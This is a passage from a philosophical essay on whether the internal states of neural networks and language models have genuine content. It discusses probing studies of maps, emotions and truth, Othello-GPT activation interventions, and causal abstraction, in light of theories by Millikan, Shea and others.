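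Neander's approach has a clear advantage for Scimeca and colleagues' feedforward networks and vision transformers. In tests, their answers depended on colour and hardly at all on shape, so a state that produces those answers would represent colour. The approach is less helpful for the network with weights (0.5, 0.5), which is equally sensitive to green and to triangles, or for ResNet20, which used several features to different degrees. There is no obvious point at which a small sensitivity becomes part of the content.

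Researchers can repeat CoinRun training with the coin in different places and see what the same procedure produces, whereas biologists can't rerun the frog's evolution in a pond full of pellets. Retraining tests the kind of counterfactual that Fodor thought nothing could make true. It shows that the procedure rewards collecting the coin, not reaching the end of the level. But the retrained agent is a new agent with a different history, so its success doesn't establish what the original agent's states were about.

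Bergman suggests that teleosemantics can accept some indeterminacy. On this view, the frog's internal state has several contents, each with its own standard of correctness. If the frog snaps at a pellet, the state is right that there is a speck and wrong that there is an insect. The state still can't have just any content, because most possible contents play no part in explaining the frog's success. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's state was right about the end of the level and wrong about the coin. This describes the case accurately, but it gives no single answer to whether the agent misrepresented its situation.

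Accepting several contents also lets in some strange ones. Every past success fits *insect before a certain future date, or pellet after it* as well as it fits *insect*. Bergman thinks teleosemanticists may exclude such candidates by relying on a distinction between natural and contrived resemblances, which many other parts of philosophy also need. The experiments on networks offer some independent support for this, at least on a theory like Neander's. If networks tend to learn features with short descriptions, they are unlikely to become sensitive to *green before Tuesday and red afterwards*, even when it fits all the training data. The experiments help less on a theory like Millikan's, because what later stages needed for success doesn't depend on which features were easy to learn.

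Some features can't occur separately. Every closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles, so no training set could include a figure with only one of these properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two such properties have the same causal powers, they may be a single property under two descriptions, and a theory of reference needn't distinguish them. Two networks could still detect triangles in different ways, one by counting edges and the other by counting corners. They would classify every complete triangle the same way, but might classify a triangle with its corners rubbed out differently.

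## Evidence from decoding internal states

In a network with two weights, the weights show how much the output depends on green and how much on triangles. Large language models are much harder to interpret because each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token, and a single activation may not vary with anything recognisable. Researchers therefore often train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein treat a successful probe as good evidence that the activations carry information about the property. On informational theories, a state must carry such information to have content, but most theories of content also require more.

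### Reading a map out of a language model

The best-known example is a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and their latitudes and longitudes. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, without changing the models' weights. At every layer, they saved the activations for the last token of the name, which in the largest model were 8,192 numbers per layer.

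The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight of its own and adds up the results to get a latitude. It does the same with a second set of weights for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights *w* that minimised

$$\sum_i (y_i - a_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda |w|^2$$

where *y* is the true latitude of place *i* and *a* is its list of activations. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the quirks of particular names. They then tested the probe on names that it had never seen, and scored it by

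$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *ŷ* is the probe's prediction and *ȳ* is the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

About 60% of the way through the largest model, *R*² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the year historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City, most of which are obscure. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 256 neurons, scored 0.93 for places around the world, so a weighted sum recovers almost as much.

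The test names were new to the probe, so it could not have memorised where those places were. Much of the connection between the names and the locations must therefore come from Llama-2's training. But the probe might still have supplied the spatial arrangement. If the network had only a separate signal for each country, the probe could learn to assign France's coordinates to France's signal, and likewise for other countries. The plotted points would then look like a map even though the network contained only a list of countries.

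Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the fraction of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a country was left out, still far better than random. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence that the network had learned the geometry, since it might instead have signals for regions that cross borders.

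### How much of the map is in the words

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings like Word2Vec's, which summarise which words occur together. No network processes the name, and the vector for "Caspian Sea" can be the average of the vectors for its two words. These embeddings gave an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion weights, scored 0.87 and 0.78.

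Averaged word vectors are the same for places or people that share a name. When Barenholtz instead used a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, *R*² rose to 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Llama-2 scored 0.82 for year of death on the same people, a difference too small to be reliable. Llama-2 was still clearly more accurate on places, with a median error of 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors.

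Word associations could provide a rough map, since the names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and the names of southern places had vectors closer to words such as "dengue". Most of the score comes from getting the country right. Guessing that each place is at the average position of places in its country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the latitude that the probe read from Llama-2 had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitude.

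That low figure understates how much information Llama-2's activations contain about location within a country. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear model could predict from country membership and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe ordered places within their countries considerably better, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. But when the probe's training left out a whole continent, the predictions for that continent were worse than guessing the average, for both Llama-2 and the word vectors.

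Barenholtz concludes only that decoding can't distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack such a model. Llama-2's states may still carry information about places, since on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, patterns among words are how information about the world reaches a language model. But the comparison undermines the idea that a decodable map must come from the network abstracting from words to places, because a probe can also recover a rough map from Word2Vec's embeddings, which Mallory argues are about the contexts of words.

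The same problem affects claims about emotions. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion. Barenholtz used averaged word vectors to classify similar stories about twelve emotions and got the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. A story about grief shares vocabulary with other stories about grief even if it never uses the word.

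### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that sort words into 45 categories such as noun and verb. To measure how much of a probe's accuracy came from its own learning, they added a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned a category and kept it in every sentence. Grammar could not help with this task, so a probe had to recognise each word and memorise its label.

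| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One middle layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One middle layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. The large probe is only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the linear one on the real labels but far better at memorising random ones, so its small advantage is poor evidence about ELMo.

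*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like natural language, in which "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, and that they are best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, still reached 74% on a random-label task. The control score seems to depend partly on the network itself, because some activations make it easier to recognise each word.

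Still, the basic precaution is sound, and researchers have adapted it to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies states from successive points in a model's written reasoning. A probe could do well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs, so one control shuffles labels only among states from the same position.

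*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This is reasonable if "encodes" means that the representation contains the information in an accessible form. But high selectivity doesn't show that the property is related to the network's training task, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrate in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*.

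Researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense was no help with the task. A probe on one of these networks could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for chance. Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been learned from other text. When the word vectors started out random, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still close to each other and above chance.

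In a more artificial version, the task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random, after the first letter, into half the strings. Probes could detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer neurons. This makes sense, since gradient descent puts little pressure on a network to discard useless information that doesn't raise the loss. On Shea's theory, the state that the probes detect wouldn't represent the *c*, because its correlation with *c* doesn't help explain how the network succeeds at the task.

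### Probing a network that has learned nothing

To find out whether training matters to a decoding result, one can repeat the analysis on a network of the same design whose weights are still random. This often works surprisingly well. Suppose a random layer *W* turns the activations *a* into *z* = *Wa*, and has at least as many outputs as inputs. Such a layer almost certainly loses nothing, so there is a matrix *W*⁺ that reverses it, and for any linear probe *u*,

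$$u \cdot a = u \cdot W^{+}z$$

A new linear probe on *z* can therefore decode whatever the old one could decode from *a*. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, so this result no longer holds exactly, but a random layer can still preserve much of the information.

Hewitt and Liang's comparison included a network with random, untrained layers that received ELMo's trained word vectors, so this baseline was only partly untrained. A linear probe on it identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% for its second. Selectivity suggests that training contributed more than these similar accuracies indicate. It was 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, where the probe had less opportunity to rely on recognising individual words. Training also made a clearer difference on the harder task of finding which word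 each word depends on grammatically, where the baseline reached 79.9% and ELMo's first layer 89.7%.

A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set. Another language model then describes each direction based on the text that activates it, for example as "words about cooking". The description scores well if it predicts which new text will activate the direction.

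Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied this procedure to models with random weights. Descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. A likely reason is that text is itself sparse, since any one word is absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves some of that sparsity. Features in random models tended to respond to particular tokens, while trained models had more features that responded to a variety of tokens. The usual scores did not reflect this difference.

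These results matter to historical theories of content, which hold that the states of a random network have no functions and represent nothing. If a method finds equally good "representations" in a random network and a trained one, its findings cannot be evidence of content that training created. The imaginary Swamp LLM, which has a trained model's weights but no training, would isolate the effect of history. The nearest real test is a random network, which lacks both the trained network's history and its structure. A difference between the random and trained networks therefore shows that training mattered, but not whether history or structure gives a state content.

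### When relations among states match relations in the world

Place names may have suggested another way in which a state could get its content. A dot on a paper map doesn't resemble a town or respond to one. The map works because the distances between dots match the distances between towns. On structural theories, internal states can represent in the same way. There is a mapping *f* from states to things in the world such that, whenever one state stands in some relation *R* to another, the corresponding things stand in a relation *S*:

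$$R(a, b) \;\Rightarrow\; S(f(a), f(b))$$

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates the idea of structural correspondence with place cells in rats. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the environment. In several models of how rats plan, the animal finds a route by running through these connections without moving. The account is attractive for language models because it doesn't require direct contact with the things represented.

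The obvious worry is that such matches are easy to construct. We can assign any hundred different activation patterns to any hundred cities, one to each, however we like. If we then define *R* as holding between two patterns whenever the first one's city is further north, the match is perfect, but we learn nothing about the network from it.

The tests on unseen names provide a partial answer. An arbitrary assignment couldn't predict where a new city is, but Gurnee and Tegmark's probe predicted the positions of thousands of new places, so the match was not an accident. It could still be a by-product of some other match, which Williams considers the more serious possibility.

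The best candidate is a match with the statistics of language. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the maps and timelines inside language models to a single pattern in text: how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same holds for words about times. The paper proves the result for simple word-embedding models and finds that its predictions also hold in larger models. If this is right, activations that match the statistics of place names will also match the places, whether or not the network uses geography.

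Williams, drawing on Shea, proposes that a structural match contributes to content only if the system exploits it. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation *R*, and the system's success must depend on how well *R* matches the relation in the world. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, and the differences happened to match some relation among nearby objects, the colours would represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. If a frog's neural activity happened to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, it wouldn't represent those distances, even if the frog's brain responded to the activity, because the asteroids don't affect whether the frog succeeds. Together these conditions exclude the arbitrary match between patterns and cities, because no layer would compute a relation that someone invented by assigning cities at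 random.

Williams thinks a language model could meet both conditions even though it handles only text. For tuned models, his argument resembles Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from post-training. A model with only pre-training succeeds by predicting text, but it might still use a match with the real world to predict well. For example, it might work out a country's true capital, then change the answer to imitate someone who is bad at geography.

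To decide between the two matches, Williams proposes changing the activations to fit either the world or word statistics better, and seeing which change helps the model more. The two changes differ where people mention a country more often with another city than with its capital, as may be true of Australia and Sydney. One existing experiment moved activations towards and away from the right coordinates, but didn't make the comparison with word statistics. Williams therefore argues only that language models might represent the world structurally. His conditions answer the worry that matches are too easy to find, but a probe can't show that a network meets those conditions.

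### Truth as the hard case

The locations of places are relatively easy to probe for because texts seldom disagree about them. Truth is harder because true statements also tend to be common, sound plausible, and contain words that often occur together, and a probe could be detecting any of these properties instead. Truth also matters more to the question of content, because a network that marks whole statements as true or false would have something much closer to a belief than a network that only has a state for *dog*.

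Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. To make memorisation less likely, they tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. They gave the network each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to assign a probability to each version. Exactly one version should be true, so they minimised

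$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. The method did slightly better on average than asking the models directly.

Nothing in the formula refers to truth, however. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so the probe may label true answers false and false answers true. The loss is also low for any property that one answer in each pair has and the other lacks, such as being what most people would say. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss doesn't distinguish knowledge from other yes-or-no features. They also showed that adding irrelevant words to the prompts could make the probe detect those words instead.

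Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both approaches in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They trained probes on ordinary statements, then tested them on the same kinds of statements with "not" added. The probes often did no better than chance and sometimes did worse. This is a serious failure for a truth detector, since anyone who believes that Paris is in France should reject the claim that it isn't. The result also recalls Chalmers's example of a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active. A probe that responds to whether "Paris" and "France" belong together doesn't detect a state with the content of either statement.

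Later work suggests that the probe's training data caused part of the problem. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that probes transferred better when their training included statements together with their opposites. They also found that a direction for how probable a piece of text is could not replace the direction for truth. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of the failure on negated statements. In their model, the activations for a statement are roughly

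$$a = m + \tau\, g + \tau p\, h$$

where *m* is an average, *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction *g* tracks truth. The direction *h* tracks whether the statement would be true with the "not" removed. If every training statement is an ordinary one, *p* is always 1 and the two directions always agree, so a simple probe learns their sum, *g* + *h*. On negated statements its output, apart from a constant, is

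$$(g + h) \cdot (\tau g - \tau h) = \tau\,(|g|^2 - |h|^2)$$

If *h* is longer than *g*, the probe classifies true negated statements as false. A network trained only on green triangles has the same problem, and the remedy for both is to train on examples in which the two features disagree. When Bürger and colleagues included negated statements in the training data, they could separate true from false statements with about 94% accuracy.

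This result shows that the early failures didn't prove that a truth-related state was absent. But negation is only one way to separate truth from its correlates. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Patrick Haller and colleagues changed how statements were presented while keeping their meaning. The activations for true and false statements became harder to tell apart as the statements became less like the pre-training text. Barenholtz, reviewing the field in 2026, still says that truth probes fail to generalise in basic ways, though he cites the work from 2023 and 2024. He didn't compare truth probes with static word vectors, which would be useful for simple facts such as which country a city is in. Much of this evidence also comes from models far less capable than current ones, so we can infer little from it about whether today's largest models have a more robust state.

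Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, to a reasonable degree, before it counts as belief-like. It should be accurate on matters that the model is in a position to get right. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation are not both represented as true. It should be uniform, so that the same kind of state represents truth across all subjects, including cities and chemistry. And the model should use it. Bürger and colleagues' probes do well on accuracy and, for simple negation, on coherence. Haller and colleagues' results count against uniformity, at least across different phrasings of the same fact.

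A probe's accuracy is an imperfect test of whether it detects beliefs, because beliefs can be false. Suppose a network has a state whose content is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A perfect probe for belief would classify this claim as one the network treats as true, and a researcher who scored the probe against the facts would record an error. Training on correct labels also pushes the probe away from such states and towards whatever fits the facts. Probes can therefore miss misrepresentation, which is what would distinguish a belief from a correlation. Herrmann and Levinstein reduce the problem by requiring accuracy only where the model is likely to be right, but researchers must then judge where that is before finding out what the model believes.

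No probe, however accurate, can show that a state meets their requirement of use. A probe reads a copy of the activations without changing the network's computation, so its score would be the same even if every later layer ignored the state it decodes.

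## Evidence from changing internal states

Researchers test whether later layers depend on a state by changing the activations partway through a run and letting the network continue. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses such changes to make three familiar philosophical conditions on representation testable. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

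Harding's main example is imaginary. BERT, an early language model, judges whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The activations pass the test for information if a probe can predict words' parts of speech from them, including in sentences the probe wasn't trained on.

To test whether a model uses some information in its internal states, researchers can remove that information and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two probabilities close to 50% each. If the model instead switches to "was", the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

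To test for misrepresentation, a researcher starts with a sentence that BERT wrongly rejects, such as one that uses "waltzes" as a noun. The researcher then changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT now accepts the sentence, the original activations misrepresented the word. A network whose activations carried no information about parts of speech could get many sentences wrong without misrepresenting anything.

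Both interventions have to leave other information unchanged, which is hard because the same activations carry information about many properties. Harding suggests training probes for the properties in rival explanations and checking that the intervention barely changes the probes' predictions. If two properties are so correlated that no intervention can separate them, she accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

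A theory of content needs the third condition to distinguish content from mere correlation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) nevertheless leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it redundant for their purposes.

Harding stipulates the task and the standard for scoring outputs, and sets aside whether a network's states mean anything without an interpreter. Dennett's soft-drink machine would meet all three conditions. Its state Q carries information about quarters, the machine uses that information, and correcting Q when someone inserts a slug would stop the machine from giving away a drink. Meeting the conditions therefore shows that a state works as a representation in a task, but not that its content is original.

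### Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board.

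Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are filled at the start. Its weights were random at first, and its input did not specify which squares were neighbours. The researchers trained one version on roughly 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The loss measured only how well the model predicted the next move.

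The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version on data that excluded all games with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

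For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose a position and one disc to turn over. They kept the probe fixed and applied gradient descent to the activations themselves:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *p* is the probe, *B′* is the board with one disc changed, and *L* is the error between the probe's output and *B′*. After enough of these steps, the probe outputs *B′*, although the moves in the input still lead to the original board.

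Suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can legally play on the empty square because this would trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap in that row, and the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another direction. So if the network uses the state that the probe found, changing the disc's color in that state should change which moves the network predicts.

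The network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Li and colleagues compared the moves that were legal on that board with the same number of the network's highest-scoring moves. They counted both illegal moves that were included and legal moves that were missed, so one wrong choice adds two errors. On 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a real game, the average was 0.12 errors, or about one wrong choice in every 17 boards. If the intervention had not affected the predictions, the average would have been 2.68. The method worked at least as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

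One edit is usually not enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which the edit hasn't changed. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after Li and colleagues had repeated the edit at several layers. The later layer may have recomputed the colour from the earlier moves, without comparing the result with anything. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network detected its own mistake.

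### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. The network's activations distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, rather than black discs from white ones. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, while a linear probe for black, white or empty reached only 75%.

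Some arithmetic explains the difference. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is

$$c = m \times t$$

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product in all four cases, so a linear probe can't calculate the product from them. If *m* is equally likely to be +1 or −1 on either player's turn, knowing *m* alone doesn't help predict *c*. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate the product, which is presumably how the earlier probes recovered the colours.

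The simpler description also allowed a simpler intervention. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, Nanda and colleagues took a fixed direction for "mine" on that square, multiplied it by a constant, and added it to the activations at every layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", although discs never leave the board in a real game.

| Change to the board | Method | Errors if the change had no effect | Errors after the change |
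|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a disc over, reachable board | Gradient descent on activations | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Turn a disc over, unreachable board | Gradient descent on activations | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Turn a disc over | Adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a square, second half of the game | Adding a direction | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Li and colleagues had therefore found a state that the network uses, but described its content in terms that suited people better than the network. Interventions based on either description succeeded, so their success alone did not show which description was better. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our own preconceptions in this way, and add that it isn't always clear which description is the natural one. If a neuron's activation were the square of the distance between two objects, one could call it a non-linear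 representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Newton's law of gravity uses the square, so a network that calculates gravity might not need the distance itself.

### How much of the board does the network use?

The interventions are strong evidence that the network uses states of individual squares, but not that it always works out the whole board before finding the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing the earliest layer at which the probes got every square right with the earliest layer at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end.

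Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network might be able to predict legal moves with a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has opposing discs around it. Changing a square still altered the predictions in the second half of the game, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for the same task. Alternatively, early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board.

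A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, took this further by examining individual neurons. Many seemed to follow rules about a small part of the board, such as changing the state of certain squares when a player has just moved on one square and particular neighbours are occupied. On this account, the network updates the board with many local rules that together usually give the right answer, rather than with a single compact procedure.

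Relying on local rules doesn't show that the network fails to represent the board. On a theory like Ruth Millikan's, a state's content depends on what later stages need from it, and they can need information about who owns a square even if earlier stages computed it with local rules. Such rules could even make genuine misrepresentation easier to find. A rule that ignores distant squares will sometimes assign a disc to the wrong player, and the network should then predict moves that would be legal if the disc did belong to that player.

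Harding's third test would look for such cases. Li and colleagues intervene whether or not the network has made a mistake, and change its encoded state of a square to a false one. This shows that a false state would mislead the later layers. The stronger test would start with an illegal move that the network chose without intervention, and correct the encoded state of a square to find out whether the network still chose that move. The version trained on championship games chooses an illegal move about once in 20 turns, so it would provide far more of these cases than the version trained on random games.

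Keyon Vafa and colleagues raised a different doubt in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). A network that has learned the structure of a domain should easily learn other tasks that depend on that structure, so they trained networks further on small amounts of data from a new task and looked at how the networks generalized to new cases. One network had learned to predict the orbits of planets very accurately, but after further training to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. In Othello, networks further trained to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong, but their mistaken boards tended to have the same legal next moves as the real ones.

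These results suggest that the training task limits the content of the states. Two boards with different discs but the same legal moves require the same prediction at that point in the game, so distinguishing them does little to reduce the loss immediately. The difference can matter later, because the same move would lead to different positions, and this may be why probes recover nearly the whole board. But how a network learns a new task from a few examples depends on which distinctions it can use most easily, as well as on which it has available. Vafa and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that these networks have a general model of their domain than against the claim that particular states stand for particular squares.

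*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) defends the more generous interpretation. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' states to the board without supervision, and that the models learned very similar features of the board. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But the models could share these features without using the whole board, because networks trained on the same games could learn the same shortcuts.

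### What if the probe does the work?

The Othello interventions rely on a probe to determine which activations to change, so it matters whether the network or the probe computed the property. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard (2024) designed a test for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but the training text never included the robot's positions in between. As the model generated new programs, a probe could still extract facts about these intermediate positions from the model's activations.

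The activations might have held only a record of the commands so far, such as "move, turn left, move", and the probe might have computed where they would take the robot. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands different meanings, as if "turn left" meant "turn right". They calculated where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained a new probe to predict this from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probe should have done about as well as the original. It did considerably worse, so the activations must already have contained something specific to the original meanings.

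This test improves on a control task with random labels because the altered language's rules are as systematic as the original's. However, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, not the model's activations. Their result supports the claim that the activations carry information about the robot, but leaves open whether the model uses that information to choose the next command.

### A network small enough to check by hand

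Changing a single state can show that the state matters, but a claim about how a network solves a problem usually involves several states and the relations between them. Causal abstraction tests such claims by mapping the network to a simpler causal model and checking whether interventions on the two have matching effects. Atticus Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard explain it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. For example, two identical shapes match two identical faces, and two different shapes match two different faces.

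The obvious method computes three values in order. *B*₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same and 0 otherwise. *B*₂ is defined the same way for the second two objects. The answer, *C*, is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a small network that does this with ordinary weights. Its inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, are each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four units:

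$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$
$$h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

If the first two inputs are the same, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the units is 1. Their sum, *p*, is therefore 0 for "same" and 1 for "different", and *q*, the sum of *h*₃ and *h*₄, does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers calculate

$$y = \max\big(0,\; |p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big)$$

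and an output of 0 means that the relations match. If both pairs are the same, *y* is 0. If both are different, the expression inside the brackets is −1.98, so *y* is again 0. If only one pair is different, *y* is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the network correctly reports that the relations don't match. The weight of 0.99 looks like a slightly inaccurate 1, but with exactly 1 the output would be 0 in every case and the network would fail.

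In the mapping, *h*₁ and *h*₂ together correspond to *B*₁, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ to *B*₂. Researchers can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run into another. Given two different shapes and two identical faces, the network outputs "no match". If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are replaced with their values from a run in which the shapes were identical, *p* falls to 0 and the network outputs "match", just as the three-step method does when *B*₁ is changed from 0 to 1. Because every such intervention has the same effect on the network's output as the corresponding change has on the method's, the three-step method is an exact abstraction of the network.

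Real networks are rarely so neatly organized. When Geiger and other colleagues trained networks on this task by gradient descent, they couldn't find separate groups of neurons for *B*₁ and *B*₂. But after they rotated the axes of the activation space, so that each new axis was a weighted combination of neurons, the three-step method fitted the networks. As in Othello-GPT, the vehicles were directions rather than individual neurons.

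The requirement that each variable have its own place in the network is substantial. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if every corresponding intervention has the same effects in two models, this doesn't determine where in the network each variable is represented. Determining this requires dividing the network's variables into separate groups and assigning each group to at most one variable in the simpler model.

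### From an imperfect match to misrepresentation

The network in the worked example never makes a mistake on its inputs, so Geiger, Harding and Icard explain misrepresentation by imagining another network that the three-step method fits almost perfectly. In this network, one pair of different objects produces the internal state that identical objects normally produce, and the network gives the wrong answer. They think it natural to say that the state misrepresents the objects as the same.

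Removing the connection from *x*₃ to *h*₃ in the worked network creates such a case. When *x*₃ is 1 and *x*₄ is 0, *h*₃ and *h*₄ are now both 0, so *q* has the value for "same" although the inputs differ. *q* is still right for every other combination of *x*₃ and *x*₄, so the network gets four of the 16 possible inputs wrong. Setting *q* to 1 in those four cases corrects the output each time, as Harding's test for misrepresentation requires.

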